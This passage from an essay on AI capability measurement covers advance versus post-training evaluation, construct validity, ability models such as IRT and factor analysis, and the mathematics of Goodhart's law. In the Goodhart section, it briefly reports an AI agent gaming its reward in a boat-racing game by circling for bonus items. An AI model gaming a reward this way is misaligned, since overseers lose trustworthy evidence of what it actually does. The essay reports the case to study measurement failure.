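# Fixing AI Capability Measures Before Training or Evaluating What Emerges Afterwards

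## The two approaches and how AI development moved between them

A capability measure is a test that scores an AI system's ability to do something, such as translate a sentence or repair a program. Developers use such measures in two ways. Under advance specification, they define the capability and its measure before training starts. Under evaluation after training, they train the system on a broad objective and then test it, or search through its behaviour, to find out what it can do. The choice affects what a score means, how easily a developer can inflate it and how an evaluator has to build the test. Developers usually combine the two approaches for today's large language models, training them broadly first and toward chosen tasks later.

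Pretraining is the broad stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples that the developer has picked for some task or style of answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against test cases.

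*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. Most benchmarks exist to measure generalisation, meaning performance on cases outside the training data. These cases may be new items from the same source as the training examples, or tasks of a different kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score alone supports only a claim about new items from the same source. Even that claim normally requires enough test items, all independent of the model and drawn from a single population. Anyone making a wider claim needs further assumptions and has to defend them.

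### Three decisions about one test

A laboratory that wants a model to be good at debugging software has to decide whether to set a measure before training, whether to steer training toward that measure, and whether to take the score as evidence of a wider ability. Discussions of capability measures often treat these as one decision, though a laboratory can make each one separately.

*SWE-bench* (2023) is a real test that would suit the laboratory. It contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault or missing feature, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. Claude 2, the best performer when the benchmark appeared, resolved 1.96% of the problems, and later models resolved far more.

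If the laboratory collects thousands of similar bug reports, rewards the model whenever its edit passes the project's tests, and keeps whichever version of the model scores highest on SWE-bench, then SWE-bench is a target measure. Its content or format has influenced training, whether through data, rewards or the choice between models. The same laboratory could pick the same benchmark on the same day and then keep it away from every training and development decision until the model is final. SWE-bench would then be a held-out measure that the laboratory fixed in advance. Or the laboratory could name no debugging test at all, train broadly, and afterwards hand the model to investigators with unfamiliar code and a free choice of what to try. They might find that it repairs faults well. They might also find that it is good at locating security holes, which nobody had thought to put on a list.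 (A milder version of testing afterwards is to run ready-made benchmarks on a finished model that nobody trained for them.)

None of this determines how to interpret the score. A laboratory can honestly make a narrow claim about a target measure, such as "The model resolves 40% of such issues in 12 Python projects." A broader claim, such as "The model is good at debugging," needs construct validity, which is evidence that the score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure, even if the laboratory never trained toward the test.

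Steering is also a matter of degree, and a developer can do it without fully intending to. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the test tasks into training. They distinguish this from contamination, where the training data contains a test's own items or answers, and do not regard it as malpractice. In their more overt examples, the developers of the Qwen models included instruction data in pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. More subtly, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures by comparing the benchmark scores of different variants. Choosing a mixture this way lets the benchmark shape the model even if no test-like material enters the data.

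*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on both target measures and held-out measures for a family of open models. The team divided its tests into a development suite, which guided its decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores it did not examine until the models were final. One development test was IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model obeys 25 kinds of constraint on its answers. IFEval was strongly a target measure, because the team trained on constraints from its taxonomy and used its scores to help choose the final 8-billion-parameter model. For the unseen suite, the team wrote IFEval-OOD, which has the same structure but 52 different constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size dropped similarly, from 80.6 to 26.1.

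Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval. The new constraints may also be harder, so the 58-point gap is not a clean measure of overfitting. A smaller comparison from the same work is better evidence. When the team left out its synthetic data for particular skills, including instruction following, the IFEval score after the first stage of fine-tuning fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed (17.6 with the data, 18.0 without). The data helped the model considerably with the listed constraints but apparently not with unlisted ones. Later training stages raised the IFEval-OOD score somewhat, to a final 24.3. A laboratory that reported only the IFEval score and called it "instruction following" would be reporting the test result accurately but might overstate the model's general ability to follow instructions.

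### From shared tests to broad pretraining and back

Advance specification came first. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace it to a funding problem at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. AI researchers had promised general abilities on short schedules. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. After years of disappointment, DARPA officials had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete learning problem, public training data, and scoring on data that the entrants had not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with developing the framework, chiefly for speech recognition and machine translation.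 Researchers had long split data into training and test sets. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a history and textbook of machine learning, reusing the same split datasets as benchmarks was new, and it transformed the field.

The ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, shows the method at its most successful. Every group trained on the same roughly 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same held-out images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates, counting an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's top five guesses. The rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 (the year of AlexNet, an early deep neural network), 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers closed the classification track after the 2017 contest.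 Holding back the test images kept the answers from leaking, but ImageNet was still a target measure that shaped the models, since its categories and format decided what everyone trained for. This hardly mattered in a contest about one task, because the entrants wanted to solve that task.

Language processing moved away from this pattern in stages. By the late 2010s, researchers were pretraining one model on general text and then fine-tuning a copy for each task, usually on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) dropped the fine-tuning. They pretrained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks, including unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. They presented each task only as text in the model's input, without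 changing its weights between tasks. The input contained an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), or typically 10 to 100 examples ("few-shot").

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result matched or beat the best fine-tuned models of the time under the same conditions. Results on other tests were mixed, and GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension sets. Most of these tests were older than the model. The change was that the training objective referred to none of them, so the developers had to run the tests to learn what they had built. They thought it plausible that these abilities would grow with scale, but they had no forecast for each task. Abilities that appear without warning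 at larger scale later became the subject of a debate about emergence.

Training toward checkable tasks returned in late 2024. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR that November for the last training stage of Tülu 3. The procedure samples an answer y to a prompt x, and a fixed program v(x, y) returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then maximises the average of

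v(x, y) − β · KL,

where KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The team used about 30,000 prompts, roughly half of them from the official training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and half built on IFEval's constraints. The gains were modest and sat mostly where the team had aimed. For the 8-billion-parameter model GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4, while the average over the whole development suite went from 64.4 to 64.8.

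Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a far larger effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on human demonstrations. The model was rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and for the layout of its responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The algorithm samples 16 answers to each question and credits each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If correctness is the only reward, a lone right answer among 16 gets a credit of nearly 4, and a right answer in a group that is half right gets 1. If all 16 are wrong, none lies above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of targeted training therefore depends on broad pretraining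 having already enabled the model to answer correctly at least occasionally.

DeepSeek's result also makes the two approaches harder to separate. The developers had fixed what counted as a right answer but had deliberately not specified how to reach one. During training, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Researchers disagree about how much of this behavior the reward created. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites two studies that found self-correction in models before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that training may have amplified existing behavior. The reinforcement-trained model, R1-Zero, was also weak in areas the rewards did not cover, such as writing and open-domain questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate model, R1, in several stages that combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on both reasoning and other material.

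RLVR spread quickly. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes it as a leading way to improve language models on mathematics and code, but treats claimed gains in "reasoning" as provisional until developers add better controls. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) surveys a growing literature on refining the optimisation and the sampling of answers. Broad pretraining continued. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models by 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, whose full details developers do not publish. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell which public tests developers targeted during training.

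### The case for specifying and the case for general training

The argument for specifying capabilities borrows from software engineering. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, a 2023 AI safety workshop paper by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, defines a capability as "a form of fine-grained specification for ML model behavior". Its running example is a pedestrian detector trained on pictures from sunny days. The detector may have excellent average accuracy on other sunny pictures but still miss a person in a wheelchair or fail in the rain. Writing those cases down as required capabilities, and building a test suite for each, exposes failures that the average hides. Ordinary software has a bug if it breaks its specification even once, but a learned model will always make some mistakes, so Yang and colleagues treat a capability as a "soft lower bound" and look for systematically high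 failure rates.

In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an older language model, to judge the sentiment of product reviews, varying only the random seed. They then tried to predict each copy's accuracy on ten other kinds of review. Adding scores on eight capabilities, such as handling negation, improved the prediction for five of the ten, while random subsets of the test data gave no similar improvement. The result is encouraging for the use of specified tests as measures, but nobody had trained the 100 models to do well on those tests. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues imagine a data scientist who uses the same capability tests "for both training and evaluation", but they did not test whether the scores would stay as informative after such training.

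Ball makes a stronger claim in a December 2025 preprint, which he wrote alone for his company, Superficial Labs. He writes that software has specifications and test suites, while language models have "benchmarks, preferences, and hope". He reserves "intelligence" for solving open-ended problems and defines capability as reliably meeting explicit requirements in a given context. His proposed method, "Capability Engineering", turns each requirement into an executable rule, checks outputs against it, corrects the failures and trains on the corrections. His best argument is that many requirements stop sounding subjective once someone supplies the context. For example, "good customer service" is a matter of taste, but a firm can require an agent to check availability before promising a delivery date.

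Ball supports this with five annotators who judged 500 model outputs. When asked only whether medical advice was good, they agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.73 when the question named concrete requirements and to 0.98 when the annotators ran a written policy and reported violations. The 0.98 does not show that the policy captures good advice, because people who run the same program should get the same output. Ball also reports 81% fewer violations than a standard method of training on preferences, across 109,500 examples. These are the company's own results for its own method, and they count violations of the rules that the method trains toward.

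Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting to avoid task-specific training. First, there are so many useful language tasks that collecting a large labelled dataset for each one is not feasible. Second, a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, so its benchmark score "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". Third, people can do most new language tasks after a short instruction or a couple of examples, and Brown and colleagues wanted systems to be just as flexible.

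The year before, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, had made a broader historical argument. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook these systems as computing became cheaper. Sutton concludes that developers should build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

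"The Bitter Lesson" argues against specifying solutions, though people sometimes read it as an argument against specifying capabilities at all. Its examples include chess and Go, which have fixed rules for who wins, and a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. In these cases the goal was settled before anyone built the system, and the methods that did best used the least human knowledge of how to reach it. DeepSeek's training run, which fixed the reward but not the route to it, fits Sutton's argument well enough. Brown and colleagues object to narrow training data and to the inflated scores it can produce, and a measure that a laboratory fixes in advance and keeps out of training avoids both problems. The two camps disagree about whether to train toward the measure, and about how well a score still indicates the wider ability once a developer has done so.

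## What a capability score can be taken to show

A SWE-bench score counts repaired issues, while "good at debugging" describes a construct, an ability that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists had already faced this problem with traits such as anxiety, because they could not check a questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed working out what else would be true if a test measured the trait, then checking whether it is. Construct validity therefore applies to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself.

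### Evidence for reading a score as an ability

Content evidence concerns what the test covers. SWE-bench contains only reported problems in Python projects, so it doesn't test work in other languages or the ability to notice a fault that nobody has reported. Convergent evidence comes from other tests of the same ability. For example, models that do well on SWE-bench should also do well on an independent debugging test. Discriminant evidence comes from tests of different abilities, whose scores should correlate less with SWE-bench scores. Criterion evidence compares the score with an outcome outside testing, such as how many faults a software team fixes with the model's help.

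Developers easily overlook discriminant evidence, which shows that a test does not measure something other than the intended ability. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) imagines that scores on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, rise and fall together across models. If both sets of scores follow scores on a geography quiz just as closely, they are no more evidence of mathematical ability than of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

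The psychologist Samuel Messick named two basic faults in tests. "Construct underrepresentation" means that the test covers too little of the ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, whose authors choose numbers that people can handle without a calculator. A test built only from AIME problems would not predict how a language model copes with larger numbers, which these models find harder. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means that the test also rewards or punishes something else. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed demand answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model can know the answer and lose the point on layout. (Multiple-choice questions can cause a similar problem, because they allow guessing.)

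Training toward a measure can make either fault worse. For example, Tülu 3's synthetic data helped with the constraints on IFEval's list but not with others. That gap in coverage would have mattered less without training on the listed constraints, because nothing in particular would have made a model better at them than at the rest.

Bean and colleagues also examined how often benchmark designers supply evidence of validity. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing by keyword, which left 2,189. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out articles that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those. The reviewers recorded how each article defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

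Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. Some compared their results with another benchmark for a similar ability (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

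These percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524) on the 46 that two people reviewed. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The 53.4% counts all articles that argued for their benchmarks' validity, regardless of the quality of the argument.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are more doubtful that it measures "logical reasoning", because its questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and because contamination has probably raised scores over time. On this analysis, Tülu 3's small gain on GSM8K is decent evidence that the model got better at school mathematics problems, but much weaker evidence that its reasoning improved.

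### What it is for a model to have a capability

All this assumes there is a fact about whether a model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to explain what that fact consists of. They start from a definition they think most practitioners use without stating: a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it does the task reliably. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks each next word. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses. Because any suitable conditions will do, a model can have an ability even if it fails to show it when given a clumsy prompt, just as someone who can spot a forged Ming vase may fail to do so in a dark room.

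Harding and Sharadin think this definition is too broad. A person who has memorised the label of every vase in the test will sort them perfectly but may still be unable to detect a forgery. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without adding the numbers.

Their own definition adds a condition. A model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across questions, its output succeeds if that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. When the output is best explained this way, they say for short that the model "tries", without claiming that it has intentions.

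An evaluator can test for trying by changing the input. A change that matters to the task should change the output, and a change that does not matter should leave the output alone. If the question becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding will answer 58, while the model with the instruction to output 57 will still answer 57. If "plus" replaces the plus sign, the answer should stay the same. The full evaluation has the following steps:

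1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail the test for trying.
4. Look for any set of conditions in which the remaining outputs reliably succeed.

Researchers already run experiments of this kind. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples written so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Another study found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known dataset of causes and effects, so its score there was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

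Under this definition, one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has the ability, but an evaluator would have to rule out every such set to show that it lacks the ability. This difference matters most for evaluation after training, where a model's failure may only mean that the evaluator's elicitation (the prompting, tools or fine-tuning meant to bring out its best performance) was poor.

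The definition also separates two reasons a score might rise. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt work partly by getting a model to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes a model that is already trying more likely to succeed. They treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but if a little fine-tuning produces good performance, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. When a developer trains a model toward a measure and the score jumps, the training may therefore have taught the model something new, or may have got it to attempt what it could already do.

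The proposed test for trying is hard to apply to translation, because almost any change to the input matters to the task. Discarding outputs where a model isn't trying can also overstate a weak model's ability, since the model may try on only a few easy questions and succeed on all of them. Harding and Sharadin accept this and advise caution when a model tries only on a narrow range of questions. They also discuss a model trained so effectively that it never produces hate speech, whatever the prompt. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it. They mention an amendment from the philosophy of action that would handle this case, but leave it optional.

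Harding and Sharadin also argue that no benchmark can define a capability. A benchmark fixes one way of testing a capability, and the way people use the model may call for another. Most capabilities have no benchmark. They find it plausible that many, such as discovering new mathematics, will never have a good and widely accepted one, because its designers would have to say in advance what success looks like. If so, some evaluation after training will be necessary, however carefully developers specify measures for other capabilities beforehand.

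### From answers to an estimate of ability

Even with a good test and a clear definition, an evaluator still has to turn a list of right and wrong answers into an estimate of ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that every way of doing this relies on a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. The common practice of reporting average accuracy fits what psychologists call classical test theory. It treats the observed score φ as

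φ = θ + ε,

where θ is the true score and ε is random error that averages to zero. Every question then counts equally.

Item response theory, which many standardised tests for people use, gives questions different weights. In its simplest form here, the probability of a right answer to question i is

σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, bᵢ sets the question's difficulty and aᵢ sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Suppose a test has two questions with b = 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. Model A gets only the first right and model B gets only the second right. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the ability that best fits A's answers is about 0.86, and for B it is about −0.86. Someone who reports "the models are equally capable" and someone who reports "A is more capable" may be looking at the same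 answers.

Jo and Wilson also describe cognitive diagnostic models, which represent ability as a checklist of skills. An evaluator decides which skills each question needs (for example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction) and allows for slips and lucky guesses. Some versions require all of those skills for a right answer, while in others any one is enough.

Theorists developed all these models for people and treated errors as noise. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for AI systems, which often make systematic errors that depend on the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding text. Most benchmarks phrase each question only one way, so the phrasing affects the score, and adding questions in the same style will not average out the effect. Jo and Wilson do not claim that any one theory is best, and ask evaluators to fill in a card that states their theory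 and its assumptions. The card would not improve a poor theory, but it would let readers see why two evaluators disagree.

### Naming the ability before or after seeing the scores

If evaluators write down a definition before they see any scores, other people can check whether the test covers it, as with the rain and the wheelchair in Yang and colleagues' pedestrian example. The danger is that developers will keep a poor definition because their training data and their comparisons with older models have come to depend on it.

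An evaluator who names an ability after looking at the scores has the opposite problem. The name will fit the data, because the evaluator chose it to fit, but several other names might have fitted too. The clearest examples come from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many test scores by a few hidden quantities. Its basic equation is

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its values on the hidden factors, L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the error specific to each test. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher chooses the number of factors, and software estimates L from the scores of many models without naming the factors.

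The scores alone do not determine which factors to name. For any invertible matrix R, Lf equals (LR)(R⁻¹f), so the factors R⁻¹f with loadings LR fit the scores exactly as well. Suppose that mathematics tests have loadings of (1, 0) on two uncorrelated factors and verbal tests have (0, 1). A researcher would call the factors "mathematical ability" and "verbal ability". Rotating the factors by 45 degrees and reversing the sign of one gives the mathematics tests loadings of about (0.71, 0.71) and the verbal tests (0.71, −0.71). The natural names are then "general ability" and "a leaning toward mathematics over language". Researchers choose between these descriptions by convention, usually preferring the simplest pattern of loadings.

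Kearns reviews two earlier uses of the method on language models. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from the scores of 29 models and called them "language modeling", "reasoning" and "comprehension". The comprehension factor had high loadings on tests that the team had labelled as domain knowledge, common sense and deductive reasoning, among others. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, so "size" would have been a defensible name for it.

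In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to name the abilities before analysing the scores. They took categories from a theory of human cognition, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, assigned tests to each, and checked whether the scores of 591 models followed that pattern. They could not get an acceptable fit, so they settled on a structure in which one factor influenced every test, and called that factor "Artificial General Ability". The failure was informative because the scores could have either supported or contradicted their original hypothesis, whereas a label chosen afterwards is not tested in this way.

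Kearns suspected that such general factors mostly reflect model size. The thesis tests this on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language puzzles. In a standard exploratory analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and was moderately related to size (R² = 0.474). Kearns then transformed the scores to allow an S-shaped relationship with ability, and let the number of parameters influence the factors directly. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

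The results only weakly support that conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, nearly the same as with size included, so the transformation alone seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis, the new method had a lower average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns also still interprets the factors after extracting them. The first, for example, has high loadings on counting objects, understanding dates and recommending films. Kearns acknowledges that a stricter test would state the abilities first.

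*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with 18 written scales for what a question demands. They include logical reasoning, several branches of knowledge, and "mind modelling", or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a description and three example questions for every level. A question that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 on mind modelling and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

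Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and checked its ratings against human ratings. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each model and each scale, they plotted how success falls as the demand rises and read an ability level off the curve. A model's ability level does not depend on which other models are in the study. They object to factor analysis because its factors are hard to interpret and change with the choice of models and benchmarks.

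The methods also combine abilities differently. In the equation x = Lf + e, a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low, and the third being higher than needed does not make up for it. This resembles the diagnostic models that require every listed skill, and it gives a reason for the failure that a user can understand.

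Zhou and colleagues used the scales to check the coverage of existing benchmarks. Many had too few questions at some levels of the ability their designers claimed to measure, or also required other abilities. These are Messick's two faults, which evaluators can count using the scales. The team also scored three features that affect how hard a question is without changing the ability it requires: how unusual it is, how much material it contains, and how easy the answer is to guess. For example, a question that requires ten correct simple additions is harder than a question that requires one, but it takes no more mathematical ability.

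The demand scales are easier to interpret because their written descriptions give them a meaning that does not depend on any model's score. It is less clear that they divide abilities correctly. Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor trained on the demand levels forecasts success on individual new questions better than their baselines, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that the levels carry useful information. But swapping the names of two scales would not change the predictions, so the names have to be justified by the wording of the scales and by people's judgement that the ratings match it.

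Kearns rejects "top-down" approaches of this general kind and argues that applying theories of human cognition to language models will cause distortion. Zhou and colleagues adapted their categories partly from research on people, but left out some, such as processing speed, that are not very informative about machines. A poor scale fixed in advance could still mislead everyone who uses it, but their method makes the mistake easier to find because other researchers can read the description and dispute it.

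Zhou and colleagues applied their scales to finished models, so their work is not an example of fixing a measure before training. A laboratory that trains broadly can still avoid choosing whichever interpretation suits it by writing its definitions before it looks at the results. Deciding before training also lets the laboratory keep the test out of the training process.

### Skill, generalisation and usefulness

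In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet questioned whether skill at a task is the right thing to measure. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on enough examples. A program that plays chess superbly may be unable to learn a new game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from that experience.

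He built a test called ARC around this definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as how to recognise objects and count, and each is supposed to be unfamiliar.

Chollet's argument counts against treating a high score on a target measure as a sign of general ability, because the developer achieved the score through relevant training. It also applies to evaluation after training. A model pretrained on much of the internet has enormous experience, and an evaluator who does not know what the training data contained cannot tell how new a supposedly new task is to the model.

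Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reply that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence, noting that psychology and neuroscience have no settled definition of it. They compare models' scores on two versions of ARC with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and find that people do not necessarily prefer the model with the higher ARC score. Success on ARC also does not reliably go with success on practical tasks such as extracting names and other details from text. They propose measuring "generality" instead, which they first define as average performance across the range of tasks that matter.

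The comparison with LMArena is less damaging to ARC than has been suggested. ARC tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, while LMArena polls people on which answers they like, so the scores should differ somewhat. If they had matched closely, it would be unclear what ARC added. The lack of a close match does count against using an ARC score to choose a model for office work.

Measuring generality brings back some of the problems it was meant to avoid. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, which is the coverage problem. A developer could also raise the average by training on every task in the set, which is what Chollet warned about.

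Dhar and colleagues say that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on very different questions. They add a second measure, generality, defined as 1/S, where S describes how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty. Taken alone, this measure can rate a weaker model as more general. If a model solves everything up to difficulty c and nothing beyond it, their formula gives S² = c³/12, so a model that stops at half that difficulty scores almost three times as high. An evaluator would have to report generality alongside the level of difficulty that the model can reach.

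Whether usefulness is enough depends on how someone wants to use the score. Harding and Sharadin imagine an auctioneer who employs a man to spot forged vases and only shows him vases he has already memorised. The man can do the job for the auctioneer's purposes. Similarly, a company that uses a model only on the kind of task it was trained for can reasonably rely on a target measure if the test resembles the work. Chollet's objection becomes important once the company wants to use the model for something new, or once a safety evaluator wants to know what else the model might be able to do.

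## What happens mathematically when a measure is optimised

A score that is good evidence of an ability across existing models can become weaker evidence once developers start choosing or training models for their scores. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that a "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, note that people often regard the law as a variant of Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's argument that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator, the more people distort both the indicator and the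 process it monitors.

Neither law specifies how far a measure can be optimised before it stops being a good guide to the goal, or whether optimising it further is harmful or merely useless. Mathematical work gives some answers, but they depend heavily on assumptions about the gap between the measure and the goal.

### Four ways for a measure and its goal to come apart

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

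The regressional variant arises because a measure never matches its goal perfectly, so anyone who selects for the measure also selects for whatever else affects it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. In AI, the model at the top of a leaderboard usually owes its rank partly to luck, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game and spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Among ordinary players, higher scores probably go with better racing.

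The causal variant occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising one does not raise the other. IFEval scores and general instruction following may well be correlated across models, because both depend on overall ability, but Tülu 3's synthetic data raised only the scores.

In the adversarial variant, someone is trying to game the measure. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies leaderboards that rank models by people's preferences between pairs of answers. One model rose from 19th place to 4th when ten copies of whichever model helped it most were added, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

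### Choosing the highest score

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. As in classical test theory, let a candidate's score be

U = V + E,

where V is the true value and E is the error. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, V has variance 1 and E has variance s². The score then has variance 1 + s². The covariance of V and U is 1, because the error contributes nothing to it.

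To find the expected true value at a given score, split V into a multiple of U and a remainder:

V = bU + W.

Choosing b = 1/(1 + s²) makes W uncorrelated with U. For normal variables that also makes W independent of U, so W averages 0 whatever the score is. Therefore

E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s²).

If the error varies as much as the true value does (s² = 1), half of any score is error on average. If the error variance is four times as large (s² = 4), the average share of error rises to four fifths.

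The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, and the highest of 10,000 averages about 3.85. The best score among 100 candidates therefore averages 2.51 × √(1 + s²). Dividing this by 1 + s² gives the winner's expected true value, 2.51 / √(1 + s²).

| Error variance | Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
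| 1 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
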